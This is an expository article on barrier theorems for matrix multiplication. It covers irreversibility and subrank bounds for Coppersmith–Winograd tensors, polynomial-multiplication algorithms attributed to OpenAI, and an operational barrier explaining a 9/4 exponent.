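The theorem from 2014 left open whether a better way of finding matrix products in powers of CW_q could prove ω = 2. *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication* defines three very general methods that start from a fixed tensor and consider all its powers:

- The solar method allows any way of setting variables to zero. It includes both the laser method and the group-theoretic approach.
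- The galactic method also allows multiplying variables by powers of a parameter λ that goes to zero.
- The universal method allows any degeneration.

Nobody knows how to find the best bound that these methods could give for a typical tensor, but one can still prove limits on it. *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication* proves that the galactic method cannot give a bound on ω below some constant greater than 2 when applied to the tensors CW_q and a family of variants. The paper gives no value for the constant, but the same constant works for every q. This matters because earlier limits for related tensors approached 2 as q grew, so a proof of ω = 2 might still have used a sequence of those tensors.

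Two papers from December 2018 extended this to the universal method: *Barriers for fast matrix multiplication from irreversibility* (Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam, 2018) and *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, 2018). Both showed that no CW_q can give a bound below about 2.168 (2.16805 in Alman's paper).

### Subrank and irreversibility

Christandl and colleagues compare the rank of a tensor T with its subrank. The rank is the smallest number of multiplications needed to compute T. The subrank is the largest r for which the unit tensor ⟨r⟩ is a restriction of T, so it is the largest number of independent multiplications that can be computed using T. The asymptotic subrank Q is the limit, as N grows, of the Nth root of the subrank of the Nth tensor power of T.

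For matrix multiplication, Strassen determined Q long before anyone knew the asymptotic rank. In 1988 he joked that, unlike Oscar Wilde's cynic, we know the value of matrix multiplication precisely. (We did not know its price.) The asymptotic subrank of ⟨n,n,n⟩ is n². It cannot be more, because each leg has only n² entries. To reach it, number the indices i, j and k so that they are centred on 0, and multiply

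- aᵢⱼ by λ to the power i² + 2ij,
- bⱼₖ by λ to the power j² + 2jk,
- the output in row i and column k by λ to the power k² + 2ki.

The exponents add up to (i + j + k)², so in the limit only the terms with i + j + k = 0 survive. Any two of the indices determine the third, so no two surviving terms share an entry. This gives about 3n²/4 independent multiplications, and in high powers the factor 3/4 does not matter.

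Let T be any tensor with asymptotic rank R and asymptotic subrank Q, and suppose that its mth power, for some large m, contains an n × n matrix product.

1. The mth power of T takes about R^m multiplications, so this proves ω ≤ β, where n^β = R^m.
2. The matrix product contains about n² independent multiplications, and the mth power of T contains at most Q^m. Hence n² ≤ Q^m.
3. Therefore β = m log R / log n ≥ 2 log R / log Q.

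The ratio log R / log Q is called the irreversibility of T. It is at least 1, since converting multiplications into copies of T and back cannot produce more multiplications than there were at the start. If it is greater than 1, the conversion loses some multiplications, and T cannot give ω = 2. Extracting K separate matrix products instead of one doesn't help, because the two conditions become K·n^β = R^m and K·n² ≤ Q^m, and the resulting lower bound on β is at least as high.

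The 2 × 2 × 2 tensor W, for example, has asymptotic rank 2 but asymptotic subrank only about 1.89. Its irreversibility is 1.089, so it cannot give a bound on ω below 2.177. The matrix multiplication tensor has irreversibility ω/2, so the theorem's limit for it is exactly ω.

### The numbers for Coppersmith–Winograd tensors

The asymptotic rank of CW_q is q + 2, so it remains to bound Q from above. Alman does this with slice rank, which limits the number of independent multiplications even if one allows any degeneration. Sort the parts of the Nth power by how often each of the six parts of CW_q occurs in them. There are only polynomially many such types, and the slice rank of all the parts of one type together is at most the number of variables they use on any one leg. Counting these variables for the most favourable type gives

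log₂ Q ≤ max over α of [H((2−α)/3, 2α/3, (1−α)/3) + (2α/3) · log₂ q].

This is the left side of the laser method's condition with 2 in place of ω. The laser method also proves that the bound is exact, because it produces independent matrix products that contain that many multiplications.

The maximum is below log₂(q + 2) because no type can use all q + 2 variables equally often on every leg. The labels of every part add up to 2, so the average label over the three legs is 2/3. Equal use would balance the labels 0 and 2 and make the average 1. The uneven use loses a factor that grows exponentially in high powers.

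| q | Asymptotic rank of CW_q | Asymptotic subrank | Standard laser bound, 16th power | Limit with merging | Limit for any degeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.755 | 2.6312 | 2.2387 | 2.168 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.572 | 2.4689 | 2.2540 | 2.178 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.344 | 2.4027 | 2.2725 | 2.191 |
| 5 | 7 | 5.776 | 2.3729 | 2.3078 | 2.219 |
| 6 | 8 | 6.445 | 2.3737 | 2.3234 | 2.232 |
| 8 | 10 | 7.706 | 2.3838 | 2.3508 | 2.255 |

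The limits in the last two columns rise with q, while the laser method works best for q = 5 or 6. The known techniques therefore did worst on the tensors with the most room for improvement.

The formula for Q also implies that if the laser method gives a bound above 2 when applied to CW_q, then Q is smaller than R, and by the irreversibility argument no other method can reach 2 from that tensor either. Alman proves this for all tensors with a similar block structure, which include every tensor that had set a record. Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 bound of 2.376 therefore already implied that their tensor could never be used to prove ω = 2, though nobody noticed for 28 years.

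### What irreversibility does not rule out

For the smaller tensor cw_q, the asymptotic subrank is 3(q/2)^(2/3), but in 2018 nobody knew where between q + 1 and q + 2 the asymptotic rank lies. At q = 2 the asymptotic subrank is 3, equal to the asymptotic rank that would have given ω = 2, so the theorem could not exclude cw₂. But if the asymptotic rank of cw_q is q + 2 for every q, these tensors cannot give a bound below 2.27.

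The group algebra of an abelian group has irreversibility 1, so the theorem gives no useful limit for it. Christandl and colleagues therefore define a "monomial" irreversibility, which counts only the multiplications extracted by rescaling variables or setting them to zero. The slice rank limit for powers of Z₃ is an example. A theorem that Will Sawin proved in 2017 implies a similar loss for every fixed finite group with more than one element.

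These results all apply to a fixed tensor. A sequence of different tensors can still give bounds that tend to 2, provided that their irreversibility tends to 1. One such sequence comes from multiplying two polynomials of length n and keeping only the lowest n coefficients of the product. Alman finds limits of 2.178, 2.168, 2.159 and 2.152 for n = 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the limit tends to 2 as n grows. The limits for the full polynomial products P(n,n), the family that OpenAI used in October, are also above 2 for every fixed n and tend to 2 as n grows.

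## The barrier theorems compared with the true exponent

The barrier theorems of 2014 and 2018 set limits below which certain methods cannot push the bound on ω. A method whose limit is above 2.25 cannot reach the true exponent. A limit below 2.25 is still correct, but the theorem of November 2026 rules out exponents below that limit for every method.

| Limit | Methods it covers | Starting tensor | Date |
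|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3725 | Standard laser analysis | High powers of CW₅ | 2014 |
| 2.3078 | Laser method with merging | CW₅ | 2014 |
| 2.255 | Any degeneration | CW₈ | 2018 |
| 2.25 | Every algorithm | Any | November 2026 |
| 2.25 | The ingredients of OpenAI's algorithm, in any combination | Polynomial multiplication | October 2026 |
| 2.2387 | Laser method with merging | CW₁ | 2014 |
| 2.219 | Any degeneration | CW₅ | 2018 |
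| 2.16805 | Any degeneration | CW₁ | 2018 |

The two limits for the laser method on CW₅, the tensor used to set the records of the time, have held up best. The standard analysis could not have come within 0.12 of the true exponent, whatever power of the tensor was used, and with merging it could not have come within 0.058. The limit for arbitrary degenerations is 2.244 for CW₇ but above 9/4 for CW₈, so no method can get the true exponent from CW₈. This does not follow from the November theorem.

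### Limits on methods are not evidence about ω

None of the older theorems was evidence about ω itself. Their proofs use properties of the starting tensor and the fact that an n × n matrix product contains about n² independent multiplications, and they would be just as valid if ω were 2 or 2.37. The standard analysis of CW₅ would have stalled at 2.3725 even if ω had been 2, so an exponent of 9/4 would not explain why decades of methods stalled near 2.37, contrary to Maier's suggestion.

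Many people instead treated the barriers as advice on where to look for a proof of ω = 2. In 2021 Quanta Magazine described the latest record as "the end of the line" for the old method, with exponent two still the goal. Given the irreversibility theorem, a natural next step was to try a sequence of tensors whose asymptotic subrank approaches their asymptotic rank. Polynomial multiplication is such a sequence. Shortly before the lower bound appeared, Li noted that nobody knew of any barrier to proving ω = 2 with polynomial multiplication, and suggested that this may explain in hindsight why OpenAI's proof uses polynomials.

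The advice about which tensors to choose was good, but the lack of a barrier did not mean that a tensor could prove ω = 2. Irreversibility measures only the loss from converting multiplications into copies of a tensor and back. The unit tensor ⟨2⟩ has no such loss, so the theorem gives only ω ≥ 2 for it, although every matrix multiplication algorithm extracts matrix products from its powers. The loss that irreversibility leaves out is in matrix multiplication itself. High powers of ⟨2,2,2⟩ require 2^(9/4) ≈ 4.76 multiplications per factor but contain only four independent ones.

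### Why the October algorithm had room

The irreversibility limit for a fixed tensor is twice the logarithm of its asymptotic rank divided by the logarithm of its asymptotic subrank. Amanov and colleagues worked out this limit for P(a,a), the product of two polynomials of length a, after combining all six orderings of its legs.

By interpolation, the asymptotic rank of P(a,a) is at most 2a − 1. For the subrank, we number the coefficients from 0, so that k = i + j, and multiply the ith coefficient of the first polynomial by λ^(2i²), the jth coefficient of the second by λ^(2j²), and the kth coefficient of the product by λ^(−k²). The exponents add up to (i − j)², so only the terms with i = j survive as λ goes to zero. The a surviving terms are independent multiplications, since each has its own output.

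The ratio of the logarithms is therefore at most log(2a − 1)/log a, which tends to 1 as a grows. The limit on ω is at most twice this bound, or about 2.249 for a = 256, 2.201 for a = 1,000 and 2.100 for a = 1,000,000. Since the limit tends to 2, the irreversibility theorem does not rule out any exponent above 2.

Large Coppersmith–Winograd tensors lose much more than polynomial multiplication tensors do. CW₁₀₀₀ takes 1,002 multiplications to compute, but its high powers contain only about 189 independent multiplications per factor. P(501,501) takes 1,001 and contains at least 501. The loss for polynomials never exceeds a factor of two, and a constant factor matters less as the tensors grow.

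Li explains why the theorems about setting variables to zero or rescaling them don't apply to the new algorithm either. Li's version of the separation step begins by taking the tensor product with an auxiliary tensor for multiplying two polynomials and keeping only the lowest p coefficients. For p = 4, the auxiliary tensor's array has ten nonzero cells, but four multiplications compute it in the limit. This saving relies on cancellation between terms, which zeroing or rescaling variables can't produce. The auxiliary tensor is also a catalyst, since most of the multiplications it adds cancel out at the end.

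The irreversibility theorem covers any degeneration, so it still applies when someone uses the new separation step on a fixed tensor. Even with this step, CW₁ cannot give a bound below 2.16805.

### What the new proofs took from the laser method

The new proofs have a lot in common with the laser method. Both take a high power of a tensor, expand it like a binomial, and keep only the summands that contain each part a fixed number of times. Both can separate the summands by multiplying blocks by powers of λ whose exponents add up to a square. Doğan and colleagues also measure the result with a variant of Coppersmith and Winograd's tensor value.

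They differ in how they treat summands that share a leg. Take Strassen's tensor from the 1980s, which consists of q sums x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ and has border rank q + 1. If one combines its nth power with the two rotations of that power, the blocks are arranged like the entries of 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrices, and each block is itself a matrix product. The laser method breaks up this outer arrangement into about 4ⁿ independent products. The new separation step makes it possible to use the outer arrangement as a matrix product too, even though the blocks inside it are twisted. In Li's comparison, the resulting inequalities are

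4 · q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³ for the laser method, and

2^ω · q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³ for the new step.

The laser method therefore replaces a 2 × 2 matrix product, whose value is 2^ω multiplications, with four multiplications. This would lose nothing if ω were 2, but ω is 9/4 and 2^(9/4) is about 4.76, so the method loses almost a sixth of the value with every three copies of the tensor.

For q = 3, the laser method gives ω ≤ 2.524 and the new step gives ω ≤ 2.3212. The irreversibility theorem shows that no method can improve on 2.3212 as long as each copy of the tensor takes four multiplications. The proof uses the upper support functional with equal weights, which limits the number of independent multiplications in high powers of the tensor. The best choice puts half of the probability on the products with x₀ and half on those with y₀. The entropies of the three legs are then 1 + ½log₂ q, 1 + ½log₂ q and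 log₂ q, and their average is (2 + 2log₂ q)/3. So high powers contain at most (4q²)^(1/3) independent multiplications per factor, or 3.30 for q = 3. The resulting limit is 2 log 4 / log 3.30 ≈ 2.3212, which the new step achieves, so the gap between 2.524 and the barrier was due entirely to the laser method.

Li had conjectured the separation lemma in the spring of 2026, partly because it would give this bound. It passed a test on the support functionals, but several attempts at a proof failed, including some that used AI models. OpenAI's preprints then proved it.

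### A limit on the ingredients themselves

Amanov and colleagues studied all the ways of combining the October proof's ingredients and found why it stopped at 9/4, which irreversibility doesn't explain. They call the result an operational barrier because it concerns a set of permitted operations rather than a starting tensor.

They work with formal expressions. The basic symbols stand for the polynomial products P(a,b) with their legs in any order, and one can combine them by direct sums, tensor products and partial direct sums along any leg. One expression counts as obtainable from another only if this follows from a fixed list of rules:

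- interpolation, separation, concavity and tripling, for every ordering of the legs,
- elementary restrictions, such as dropping a summand or shortening a polynomial,
- standard identities, such as the rule for multiplying block matrices.

One can apply the rules in sequence, in parallel, and inside larger sums and products. Two expressions can describe the same tensor even though no rule connects them, so a limit on derivations is easier to prove than a limit on algorithms.

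The proof assigns a number F* to every expression. For a ≤ b and any order of the legs,

F*(P(a,b)) = ((3a − 1)/2)^(1/4) · ((a + 2b − 1)/2)^(3/4).

F* is additive over direct sums and multiplicative over tensor products. For partial direct sums, F*^(4/3) is additive instead. Therefore F*(⟨r⟩) = r and F*(⟨k,l,m⟩) = (klm)^(3/4), so F*(⟨2,2,2⟩) = 2^(9/4).

Suppose no rule ever produces an expression with a larger F* than the one it started from. If the rules turn r multiplications into an n × n matrix product, then

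n^(9/4) = F*(⟨n,n,n⟩) ≤ F*(⟨r⟩) = r,

so the derivation gives no exponent below 9/4. In optimisation, such a function is called a dual certificate: it proves that no solution can be better than a certain value, without anyone having to search through the solutions.

The smallest polynomials show how close some of the rules come to violating this condition:

| Tensor | F* | F*^(4/3) | Cost by interpolation |
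|---|---|---|---|
| P(2,1) | 1.682 | 2 | 2 |
| P(2,2) | 2.5 | 3.393 | 3 |
| P(2,3) | 3.218 | 4.750 | 4 |
| P(2,4) | 3.885 | 6.107 | 5 |

Concavity turns two copies of P(2,2) into P(2,1) and P(2,3), and the total in the third column falls from 6.786 to 6.750. Tripling turns P(2,4) into three products of value 2 each, and the total falls from 6.107 to 6. Amanov and colleagues prove that the same holds for all lengths and for the remaining rules. Their versions of F* for rectangular matrices show that the rules cannot improve the rectangular bounds either. Earlier in October, proofs that the original analysis for square matrices was optimal, based on a similar function, had appeared in two GitHub repositories. The operational barrier is stronger because it covers every combination of the ingredients.

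F* also explains why the October bounds approach 9/4 so slowly. On P(a,a) it equals (3a − 1)/2, while interpolation uses 2a − 1 multiplications, up to a third more. For a fixed length a, the rules therefore cannot turn copies of P(a,a) into a bound below

(9/4) · log(2a − 1) / log((3a − 1)/2).

| Length a | Limit from F* | Irreversibility limit is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.379 | 2.299 |
| 1,000 | 2.338 | 2.201 |
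| 1,000,000 | 2.296 | 2.100 |

With two polynomials of equal length, no combination of the rules could have beaten the August 2026 record for lengths below 137.

The certificate also provides a test for new degenerations. Adding one to the list can lead to a bound below 9/4 only if it increases F* for some ordering of the legs. For example, adding Strassen's extraction of about 3n²/4 independent multiplications from an n × n matrix product doesn't help, since 3n²/4 is smaller than n^(9/4).

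### What the November theorem settles about F*

F* obeys the rules for spectral points, but only for the listed operations. A true spectral point has to respect every restriction between tensors, including those nobody has found. In October, a month before OpenAI published a proof, Amanov and colleagues had F* as a candidate for the lower bound, but they did not know whether it agrees with a true spectral point on the polynomial and matrix products. If it does, that point would have the value 2^(9/4) at ⟨2,2,2⟩, and ω = 9/4 would follow from Strassen's duality.

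The November theorem settles the part about matrix products by guaranteeing a spectral point with p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 3/4, whose value on every ⟨k,l,m⟩ is (klm)^(3/4), the same as F*. This also settles whether any spectral point attains ω while treating the three legs equally, which Amanov and colleagues had listed as unknown. The exact exponents for rectangular matrices similarly give spectral points corresponding to the rectangular versions of F*.

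The question is still open for polynomial products. Agreement with F* would have implied ω = 9/4, but the converse doesn't follow. The known inequalities leave a fairly narrow range. For P(2,2), the geometric mean of a spectral point's values over the six orderings of the legs is at most 3, and at least (10/3)^(3/4) ≈ 2.467 if the point attains 9/4. F* has the value 2.5, close to the lower end. For long polynomials of length a, the same inequalities allow values between about 1.48a and 2a, and F* is about 1.5a.

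Finding a degeneration that increases F* would show that F* does not agree with any spectral point. By the November theorem, such a degeneration could not lower the exponent, but it might give better bounds for polynomials of a fixed length and so help find algorithms with smaller blocks.

### Can Coppersmith–Winograd tensors reach 9/4?

The lower bound also raises the question of whether the tensors CW_q, which held the record for so long, can give a bound of 9/4. It has been known since 2018 that they cannot prove ω = 2. To give 9/4, CW_q needs an asymptotic subrank of at least (q + 2)^(8/9). CW₇ just meets this condition, with a subrank of 7.087 against the required 7.050. CW₈ just misses it, with 7.706 against 7.743, and the shortfall grows with q. The smaller tensors cw_q can reach 9/4 only if their asymptotic rank is below their border rank of q + 2, because otherwise they cannot give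 a bound below 2.27.

That leaves CW₁ to CW₇. The most promising may be CW₁, which multiplies two polynomials of length 3 and keeps the lowest three coefficients. The standard laser analysis never got below 2.63 with it. But according to Li, it was the main test case in OpenAI's preprint of 24 September, which reached 2.258 with the new separation step. The remaining gap is less than 0.008, and no known barrier rules out closing it.

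Strassen's duality turns the question into one about spectral points. CW_q can give 9/4 exactly if every spectral point φ satisfies

φ(CW_q) ≥ (q + 2)^(4p/9), where p = log₂ φ(⟨2,2,2⟩).

All the explicitly known spectral points meet this condition for q up to 7. They have p = 2, so their value at CW_q only needs to be at least (q + 2)^(8/9). The asymptotic subrank is already that large for these q, and no spectral point is below it. The points with p = 9/4 must have the value q + 2 at CW_q, the largest that the border rank allows. Nobody has a formula for any of these points. If one of them has a value below 3 at CW₁, then CW₁ cannot give the true exponent.
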